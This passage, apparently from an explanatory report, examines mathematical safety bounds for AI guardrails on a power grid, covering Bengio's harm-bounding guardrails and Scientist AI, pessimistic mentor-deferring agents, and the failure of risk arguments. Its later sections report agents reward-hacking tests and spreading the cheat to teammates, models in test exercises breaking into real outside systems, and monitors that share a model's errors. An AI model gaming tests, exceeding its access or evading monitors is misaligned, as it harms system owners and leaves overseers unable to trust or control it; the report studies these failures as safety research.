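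In the guaranteed-safe framework, the weighted theories would serve as the world model and the guardrail as the verifier. Developers don't have to define harm exactly, but they do need a source of data about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The guardrail assesses each action as it comes up. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* contrasts this with testing before deployment, which covers only special cases and which an AI system might recognise as a test.

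### The most cautious plausible theory

Each theory τ has a prior P(τ), its weight before any data arrive. After t observations, written Dₜ, Bayes' rule gives the theory a posterior P(τ | Dₜ) proportional to its prior times the probability it assigned to those observations. Theories that predicted the data well gain weight relative to the others.

- τ* is the true theory, which must be in the set and have a prior above zero.
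- x is the context, here the state of the grid and the action under consideration.
- H = 1 means that harm occurs.
- P(H = 1 | x, τ, Dₜ) is the probability of harm in that context if τ is true.

The simplest result, Proposition 3.3, assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source and that no two theories make identical predictions. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Then, with probability 1, there is some number N such that after N or more observations

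P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Dₜ) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, Dₜ)

With enough data of this kind, the true theory ends up with the largest posterior. The product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large for τ̃ as for the true theory. Since τ̃'s posterior is no larger, its harm probability must be at least as large. A guardrail can therefore treat τ̃ as true without underestimating the probability of harm.

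The proposition doesn't give a value for N, so a regulator can't tell whether the data are already sufficient. Grid data also violate the independence assumption, because today's demand resembles yesterday's and the controller's actions affect what it observes next.

### A bound that holds at every step

Without independent data, the true theory may never come out on top. Bengio and colleagues instead prove that its posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far. According to Proposition 4.2, for any δ above zero, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

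P(τ* | Dₜ) ≥ δ × P(τ*) at every time t

If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, its posterior has at least a 95% chance of never dropping below 0.005.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, W = 1/P(τ* | Dₜ), which rises when the true theory looks less plausible. Suppose two equally weighted theories describe a relay. The true theory gives it a 50% chance of sticking in each test, and the rival theory gives it 90%. W starts at 2. If the relay sticks in the next test, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.36 and W rises to 2.8. If the relay works, the posterior rises to 0.83 and W falls to 1.2. Each result has a true probability of one half, so the average of W after the test is still 2.

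The same happens with any number of theories. To average the next value of W, we multiply each possible value by the true probability of the observation that leads to it and add the results. That probability is also in the denominator of W, so it cancels, leaving the current W multiplied by a total probability of at most 1. W is therefore a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. If a supermartingale is also never negative, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k, the same rule that makes danger scores work. Setting k to 1/δ gives the proposition.

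The guardrail can now drop theories safely. It ranks them by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Proposition 4.5 covers the theories it keeps, a set called Iα. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every context,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Dₜ) ≤ the largest P(H = 1 | x, τ, Dₜ) among the theories τ in Iα

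The combined posterior is at most 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least α. By Proposition 4.2, the true theory's posterior probably stays above α.

Suppose the controller proposes a switching operation, and three theories about the grid remain. Under theory A, which has a posterior of 0.90, the chance of a blackout is 0.001. Under theory B, with a posterior of 0.08, it is 0.05. Under theory C, with a posterior of 0.02, it is 0.9. The weighted average is about 0.023, so a guardrail that limits this average to 0.03 would allow the operation.

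| α | Theories kept | Bound on the harm probability | Confidence if the true theory's prior was 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.001 | None |
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.05 | Just under 50% |
| 0.01 | A, B and C | 0.9 | Just under 90% |
| Just below 0.005 | A, B and C | 0.9 | 95% |

With α at 0.05, the guardrail drops theory C and the bound is 0.05. But if the true theory's prior was 0.1, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.005, so the guardrail has to keep theory C and the bound rises to 0.9. Proposition 3.3 would also select theory C, because its product of 0.018 is the largest, even though a blackout is 900 times less likely under the leading theory.

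The true theory's prior matters a great deal, but nobody knows it because nobody knows which theory is true. Adding more theories makes the set more likely to contain the true one but leaves less prior weight for each. For example, if a theory's prior halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, a theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α must be even smaller.

The requirement is stricter for catastrophic harm. When the bound fails, the guardrail may allow any action, so δ counts towards the total risk. Suppose the regulator splits a limit of one in a million per year equally between failures of the bound and the risk of the actions that the guardrail allows. Then δ can be at most one in two million. With a prior of 0.1 for the true theory, α must be below one in 20 million. At one action per second, the limit for each action would be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. A single theory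 with one 20-millionth of the posterior could block an action by assigning it a risk above that limit. The regulator counts δ only once a year, because the proposition covers all times together.

The method has an advantage when the record of harm can't be trusted. One theory might predict whether a blackout has occurred, and another whether the monitoring system has recorded one. As long as the monitors work, no amount of data will distinguish the two theories. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both. If tampering with the monitors counts as harm under one of them, the guardrail can block the first attempt without any earlier example to learn from.

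### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game small enough for exact calculation. The game is a slot machine with ten arms, a standard test problem known as a bandit. This one explodes and ends the game if a payout is too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each arm has up to ten known features, and a hidden list determines which features raise the average payout. The simulated player starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories, one for each possible list, and updates them after each payout. A game lasts at most 25 steps.

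They ran 10,000 games with each of four guardrails and varied the limit on the harm probability. A game ended if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

| Guardrail | Harm probability compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true one, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Posterior average | The weighted average over all theories | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths and generally less reward than "cheating" at higher ones |
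| Proposition 3.3 | That of the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, although its assumption of independent data was false |
| Proposition 4.5 | The highest among the theories kept | From reckless to almost inactive, depending on α |

A loose limit was unsafe even when the risk was known perfectly. If every step carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of one within 25 steps is 93%.

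With α close to 1, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 rarely rejected an arm, and players died often. They also earned more, until at a limit of 10% early deaths began to reduce the total reward. With α close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

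A separate test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, which least need a guardrail.

These underestimates are consistent with the proposition. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, it gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies only at very cautious settings, where the guardrail blocks almost every action. The experiment confirms that caution can prevent deaths, but it gives little reason to expect that a guardrail covered by the guarantee would also be useful.

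### An agent that defers to a mentor

A guardrail that rejects nearly every action helps only if someone else can run the power grid. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to limit excessive caution, an idea they take from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020).

Cohen and Hutter build the caution into the agent itself. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes them from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds β. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With β at 0.95, it would consider theories A and B from the grid example, and with β at 0.99 it would also consider theory C.

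At each step, the agent also samples one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn under them. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the agent asks the mentor to choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of its asking for help falls to zero.

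Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, and it doesn't require the designers to describe E or even think of it. Let μ be the true world and w(μ) its prior weight. Now imagine a second world, μ_E, that is identical until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. If c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ, then

Pr(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ))

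Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. By the supermartingale argument, the true world probably keeps enough weight for μ_E to remain among the models the agent considers. In μ_E, causing E leaves the agent with no reward, so it prefers another action or hands over to the mentor.

The set of models must include μ_E, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model a computer can run within stated limits on time and memory. The event must be simple enough to detect within similar limits. For a guarantee of one in a million, with w(μ) at 0.1 and c_E at 0.001, the agent would need to consider models holding 99.99999999% of the posterior. The designers could make this easier by letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, which should raise the weight of the true world.

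The guardrail's guarantee, Proposition 4.5, bounds the risk of a specified harm for each action, while the pessimistic agent's theorem bounds the chance that the agent ever causes an unprecedented event, whether or not anyone has specified that event. This is attractive for irreversible harms, which must be prevented the first time. But if the agent's history already includes a national blackout, the theorem does not protect against a second. The guarantee also discourages welcome novelties, such as a faster way to restore power.

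The guarantee also doesn't cover the mentor's mistakes, and a human mentoring an agent on a power grid might have only seconds to respond. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal because its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. They do show that the agent can be cautious without merely imitating the mentor. In a toy example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

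Later work is about how well an agent can avoid catastrophe in a limited time. Learning theorists usually accept a total shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of steps. A shortfall equal to the square root of the number of steps would mean 1,000 errors in a million steps, which is fine if each error is small and can be repaired. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead requires the total shortfall to shrink towards zero, so that the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor over the whole period.

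*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. The agent can follow a policy that works in familiar conditions or do nothing, and it learns only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. For independent inputs, the average shortfall per step shrinks over time, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the number of input variables. A power grid has thousands of these variables, and doing nothing there is often dangerous.

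### The Scientist AI predictor

The guardrail and the pessimistic agent both need a posterior that nobody can calculate exactly for a rich set of theories. Bengio hopes neural networks can estimate it. He argues that, given more computing power, such estimates can converge on the true posterior even with finite data, so the safety bounds could improve as AI grows more powerful. But more computing power would not make up for missing evidence about the grid.

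If training gave a network goals of its own, it might underestimate the risk of the specific actions that served those goals, which would be more worrying than random errors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the right kind of training makes this improbable. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, describes the aim in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), as honest predictions from an AI without goals of its own.

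The central component of the Scientist AI design is a predictor, Q, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Training pushes Q towards Pₙ, the posterior after n observations. The training data separate facts from claims, so "the engineer said the line was safe" counts as evidence that the engineer said so, and Q must still estimate whether the line was safe. Bengio and colleagues hope that Q will learn to explain what people say, including the goals and deceptions behind it, without imitating the speakers.

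Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Suppose developers rewarded an electricity demand forecaster for its accuracy after deployment. The forecaster might learn to predict shortages that prompt the grid operator to schedule power cuts, because scheduled cuts make demand easy to predict. Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset. If people later record what happened after a forecast, those records can be added to the dataset for a future training run, but they can't affect the current one.

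The formal definition uses reshufflings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled version alike. In one of the paper's examples, published forecasts influence whether a point moves left or right along a line, and swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. A predictor with the same symmetry can't steer the point to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the point to zero, which the swap leaves in place, so the protection depends on the world's symmetries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour.

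### The guardrail's log-odds threshold

Before the system releases an answer q in context c, a guardrail uses the predictor to compare the risk of releasing it with the risk of staying silent:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, no answer)

Here H is the harmful event and logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A negative difference counts as zero. The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold that the paper calls α, which is unrelated to the α that selects theories in Proposition 4.5.

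A rise in risk from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 10% to about 18%. So the threshold limits how much an answer multiplies the odds of harm, whatever their starting level. To avoid infinite values, the final safety measure also raises any probability below a small cut-off to the cut-off itself. If that cut-off were one in 1,000, a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 would not change the measure.

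If each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and these increases add up, a thousand answers multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole deployment compared with a system that never answers. They call a predictor dangerous if, judged by the posterior Pₙ, its deployment behind the guardrail would exceed A_safe. Keeping each answer below its own threshold doesn't guarantee that the total stays within A_safe, so a real deployment would need a separate argument that it does.

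The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is usually true for a chatbot but not for a grid controller. The paper leaves cases where inaction is unsafe to a separate analysis and suggests a conservative default action for them, such as switching to a backup controller.

### What the 2026 theorem bounds

With enough computing power, the predictor should approach Pₙ, and if Pₙ itself is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor becomes safe too. Real training stops earlier, though, and might pass through dangerous predictors on the way. Theorem 5.26 covers every stage of training:

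Pr(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from Pₙ. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's settings are still random. Training can multiply the share within a band by at most C_bad. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall share, which is an average over the bands, has the same limit. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the bound is one in a million.

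The mathematics is simple because the result depends mostly on its assumptions. The theorem requires that C_bad exists and that training never reaches a kind of predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. The bound is useful only if C_bad × R_shell is also small. The paper argues for this informally and concedes that neither quantity is directly computable. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would prove little. Random networks are almost never accurate, so sampling them would reveal very little about what share of accurate predictors are dangerous.

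The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, but assuming independence is a serious problem. A network that misunderstood one type of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so the chance might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In a more detailed version of the argument, the paper acknowledges that harmful errors could be much more likely than it estimates if they lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

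The argument applies poorly to a grid blackout, because a single bad switching decision during a storm may cause one. The theorem is more relevant to an AI system that gradually escapes human oversight, because the system would have to deceive its guardrail repeatedly.

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm. This removes an important reason for dangerous predictors to become more common, but whatever helps a network learn quickly might also happen to make it underestimate a certain harm. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether features of the training process can identify dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. If they can, that would be a warning sign.

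Even a proven bound of one in a million would differ from the figure on the grid certificate, because it would limit the chance that a training run yields a dangerous predictor and would not refer to any period of time. A predictor that isn't dangerous in the paper's sense may still increase risk by up to A_safe, so a regulator would have to add A_safe to the chance of a bad training run.

The theorem also leaves out several routes to catastrophe. People might deliberately misuse an honest predictor, and attackers might feed it deceptive questions. The predictor might also make honest, uncoordinated mistakes because it lacks data or computing power. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, says Bengio believes developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The theorem covers only a single predictor, and the safety of agents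 built on that predictor is left to future work. Wiblin also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

The most important omission for the grid is a hazard that the posterior itself misses. Suppose a new type of solar inverter can set off violent voltage swings, and nothing in the data points to this. Pₙ would put the risk near zero, and a predictor that matched it perfectly would count as safe. The guardrail would approve a switching operation that caused a blackout, even though training had worked as intended.

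## What a bound is worth when its assumptions may be false

If a new type of solar inverter set off a blackout, the mathematical proof behind a certificate would still be valid, but for a grid without that inverter. A regulator needs to know the risk in the actual country, where some of the certificate's assumptions may be false.

### The risk outside the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. The laws of probability then give

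P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A certificate supplies only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 1% chance that the grid's world model is wrong in a way that matters, and that the yearly risk of a blackout is then 1%. With the certified one in a million,

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about one in 10,000 per year, which is a hundred times the certified figure and no better than the human operators in the earlier example. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so tightening the certified bound to one in a billion would reduce the total by only about 1%.

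The two invented figures matter far more than the certificate does.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Yearly blackout risk if it is wrong | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a million |

In the third row, a grid run with a faulty model is only as dangerous as one run by people, and the total only doubles. This is possible because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. But the risk could also be much higher than under human operators, because a controller that searches the model for the cheapest way to run the grid may tend to select plans whose dangers the model leaves out.

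One objection is that an error in the argument behind an estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that doubt about the argument can never be removed completely. They accept this, but a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

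Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is equally likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose their reasoning raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but there is a 90% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the original estimate should stand. The combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original.

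### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by dividing it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, all of which have been wrong in past arguments.

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from the rate at which it loses heat. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.
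- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected reactions involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

There are no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so the paper uses error rates from other fields. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

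These figures make a one-in-a-billion chance of error hard to believe, but they don't give an error rate for safety certificates, because many statistical slips leave a paper's conclusion intact and some serious errors never lead to a retraction. The rate would also differ for machine-checked proofs, which make calculation errors very unlikely but don't protect against a mistaken theory of how grids fail or a model that omits an important part of the grid.

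### The collider dispute

The main test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One hypothetical danger is a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact. In 1999, physicists argued from the effects of natural cosmic-ray collisions that the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

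The case for safety did have a gap. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. When they corrected for this effect, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw when the stakes are high, though it gives no reason to think that missed flaws usually conceal a disaster.

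The worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a layered answer in 2008. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. If they could do that too, black holes made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The 2008 paper gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A figure that small can only be the risk assuming the argument is sound, because nobody can be that sure the argument contains no mistake.

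Ord and colleagues asked what it would take for the risk to be acceptable. If society tolerates at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the second term of the formula must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a value that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

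The physicists' supporters could reply that the layers are such an argument, since each one covers cases in which another fails. Ord and colleagues agree that layers make the case much stronger. The remaining dispute is over the probability of disaster if all the layers fail, and there is almost nothing on which to base an estimate. A critic could also borrow the answer about the pencil and say that once physicists have excluded every known mechanism, the remaining fear has no more basis than the fear of dropping a pencil. The collider's years of harmless operation since then don't settle the matter, because neither side thought a disaster was likely.

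For a power grid the second term is easier to estimate, because grids do fail and engineers can study how.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear power allows a more direct check, because reactors have been running long enough to compare predictions with accidents. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) examined three new designs whose suppliers or operators predicted between one and seven core-damage accidents in 10 million reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had had eight such accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or one in about 1,900. That rate is roughly 700 to 5,000 times the predicted rates.

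Raju calculates that the chance of the true accident rate being as low as predicted is at most about one in 100 billion, even if the three meltdowns at Fukushima are counted as one and safety improves as the industry gains experience. But the accidents happened at old reactors, and the predictions are for new ones. Raju also assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50, which almost rules out in advance a design that is a thousand times safer. The record therefore doesn't support the predictions, but it doesn't show that they are false.

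Comparing estimates and accidents for the same reactors is fairer. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, gives model estimates for operating American plants that average about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years. American plants have had one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the estimated average rate, the chance of at least one in that time is 17%, so the record is consistent with the models' estimates. It doesn't confirm them, partly because plants have changed a great deal since 1979.

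The worldwide accident record is harder to interpret, because analysts disagree about what to count. If the American average applied everywhere, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would be 0.76. For each count, the table gives the probability of at least that many accidents at that rate, assuming accidents are independent.

| Number of accidents | What the count includes | Chance of at least this many |
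|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 4% |
| 6 | Three less severe fuel meltdowns as well | 1 in 7,000 |
| 8 | The same, with Fukushima as three | 1 in 700,000 |

Another analyst counted 11 by including early experimental reactors. Raju counts Fukushima as three because each of its reactors contributes to the total of reactor-years. That is right for calculating the average rate per reactor, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence against the models.

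Siu and colleagues reject the worldwide comparison itself, because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. Even within the United States, estimates for different plants vary more than tenfold. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) adds that the industry fixes weaknesses after accidents, so the record doesn't come from one unchanging process. These are good reasons not to use the world average as the risk of a particular plant. They are less convincing reasons to trust predictions of very low risk, because a new plant has no record of its own to support such predictions.

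Nuclear risk models seem more reliable in their parts than as a whole. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates assigned to components generally agree with operating experience. The larger problem is what the models omit. Analysts added detailed fire scenarios only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and accidents during shutdown only after a French study around 1990. According to the National Academies, risk assessments for Japanese plants covered only events that began inside the plant, which excluded tsunamis. Published uncertainty ranges usually reflect doubt about failure rates, but not errors in the model or hazards nobody has thought of.

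Aircraft makers have also underestimated failure rates. Raju notes that Boeing estimated the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000.

### Moving the difficulty into the world model

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool, makes a related objection to guaranteed-safe AI. He argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world. He would rather people worked out directly what could go wrong. The mismatch can begin inside the computer, since neural networks calculate with rounded numbers and a proof that treats those numbers as exact applies to a different network.

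Dickson makes the same case for biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has tens of trillions of cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data on the body's initial state.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the burden of proof moves, but his alternative also depends on a world model, though an unwritten one. People who list what could go wrong on a grid rely on their beliefs about how grids work, and a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit enough for others to challenge. Supporters of guaranteed safety also have some ways to make the proof depend less on an accurate model.

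A model can be inaccurate and still give a valid bound if it errs by allowing too many possibilities. The grid model, for example, can allow any demand within 20% of the forecast, and the bound will hold as long as the true figure stays in that range. But the controller must then guard against combinations that never occur, which raises the bound or forces it to run the grid less efficiently. This method also works only for quantities that somebody thought to include, so widening the range of demand would not account for the new solar inverter.

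Engineers can also check the assumptions while the system runs. If a monitor caught nine out of ten model failures in time for a safe backup to take over, the total risk in the first example would fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 91,000 per year, which is still 11 times the certified figure. But the same people probably chose what to model and what to monitor, so the monitor may miss the same failures that they left out of the model.

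They can instead prove a narrower claim, such as that the controller never sends a command to open more than two major lines at once. This claim deserves more confidence, but it covers less of the blackout risk, and someone still has to estimate the rest.

General-purpose AI systems are difficult for all these methods, partly because, as Jackson and colleagues note, a language model can fail in ways that hide the error.

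### Safeguards that fail together

Many low probabilities come from multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. In 1966, according to Raju, General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe for its reactors by assuming that three major subsystems would each fail once in 100 years and multiplying those rates. Multiplying them is correct only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in that year would be about one in 100 billion.

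Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this to methods for making AI systems safe. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, the probability that they all fail is one in 10 billion when their failures are independent and one in ten when they always fail together. Even slight dependence can make the first figure far too low. If there is a 1% chance of something that disables all ten, the combined risk is at least 1%, a hundred million times the first figure, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness won't bring it below 1%.

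The grid has the same problem. An emergency cut-off that stops nine out of ten failures cuts a controller's risk from one in 100,000 per year to one in a million. But if half of the controller's failures come from faulty sensors, and the cut-off reads the same sensors, it can't stop those failures, and the combined risk is 5.5 in a million.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model learning to deceive early in training, or tasks on which judging an answer is as hard as producing one. Three techniques that are cheap and easy to add to current models shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Bengio's Scientist AI had fewer weaknesses, but it could perform worse, which developers may be unwilling to accept.

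Two other techniques complement each other better. In one, AI systems debate in front of a human judge. This might expose early deception, but it fails if the debaters collude. In the other, developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. This doesn't depend on a second AI, but it may come too late if the model already deceives. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

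Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement instead of measured failure rates. Two techniques with the same weakness might also fail at different points, one under mild deception and the other only under severe deception. Still, the comparison suggests considering how often safeguards fail together when choosing them. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, both fail 5% of the time. If the second instead fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail only 3% of the time.

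Failures can also spread from one AI system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. Vaid instructed them not to cheat by writing code to satisfy that test, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

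Suppose four such agents check a change to the grid's software in turn. If each independently cheats 7% of the time, all four cheat in about one in 42,000 cases. If instead the first cheats 7% of the time and each of the others follows 94% of the time, all four cheat in about one in 17. The comparison is rough, because the team instructions also mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents without teammates to cheat.

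Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents who saw it from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread evidently depends on the task.

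Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw that a cheat had been accepted. The results therefore don't give a general rate at which AI agents corrupt one another. They do show that a failure rate measured on isolated agents can be badly wrong for a team, which is a reason to test agents together before multiplying their failure rates.

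### A false assumption of isolation

Developers often test dangerous abilities in an environment cut off from the internet, because a system that can't reach the outside world can't attack it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the assumption of isolation was false. Its models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

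If isolation had held, the risk of such an intrusion would have been zero. As is standard in these tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products, so once isolation failed, little except their own behaviour could prevent an intrusion. Anthropic judged that behaviour reckless and biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. One model did stop when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode.

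The four incidents were not independent either, because the same outside partner had built all the exercises. Anthropic later tried several kinds of monitor on the records. The kind that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning, but other monitors would have caught it. A monitor that relies on a system's account of its own actions can share that system's errors, so nobody should multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

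These cases came from a search for failures, so they don't show how often isolation fails in general. But a developer who claims that a contained system poses no risk should give the probability that the containment works and explain what would stop the system if the containment failed.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Nobody can measure the chance that the grid model is wrong, or the chance of a blackout if it is. Two experts could defend estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Instead of choosing a single figure for each chance, the analyst can use every probability the evidence doesn't rule out, as with the unweighed car, and report the lowest and highest results.

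Suppose that experts agree only that the model has between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the yearly risk of a blackout would then be between one in 10,000 and one in ten. If the model is right, the risk is somewhere between zero and the certified one in a million. The limits on the total are

- lowest: 0.001 × 0.0001 = one in 10 million
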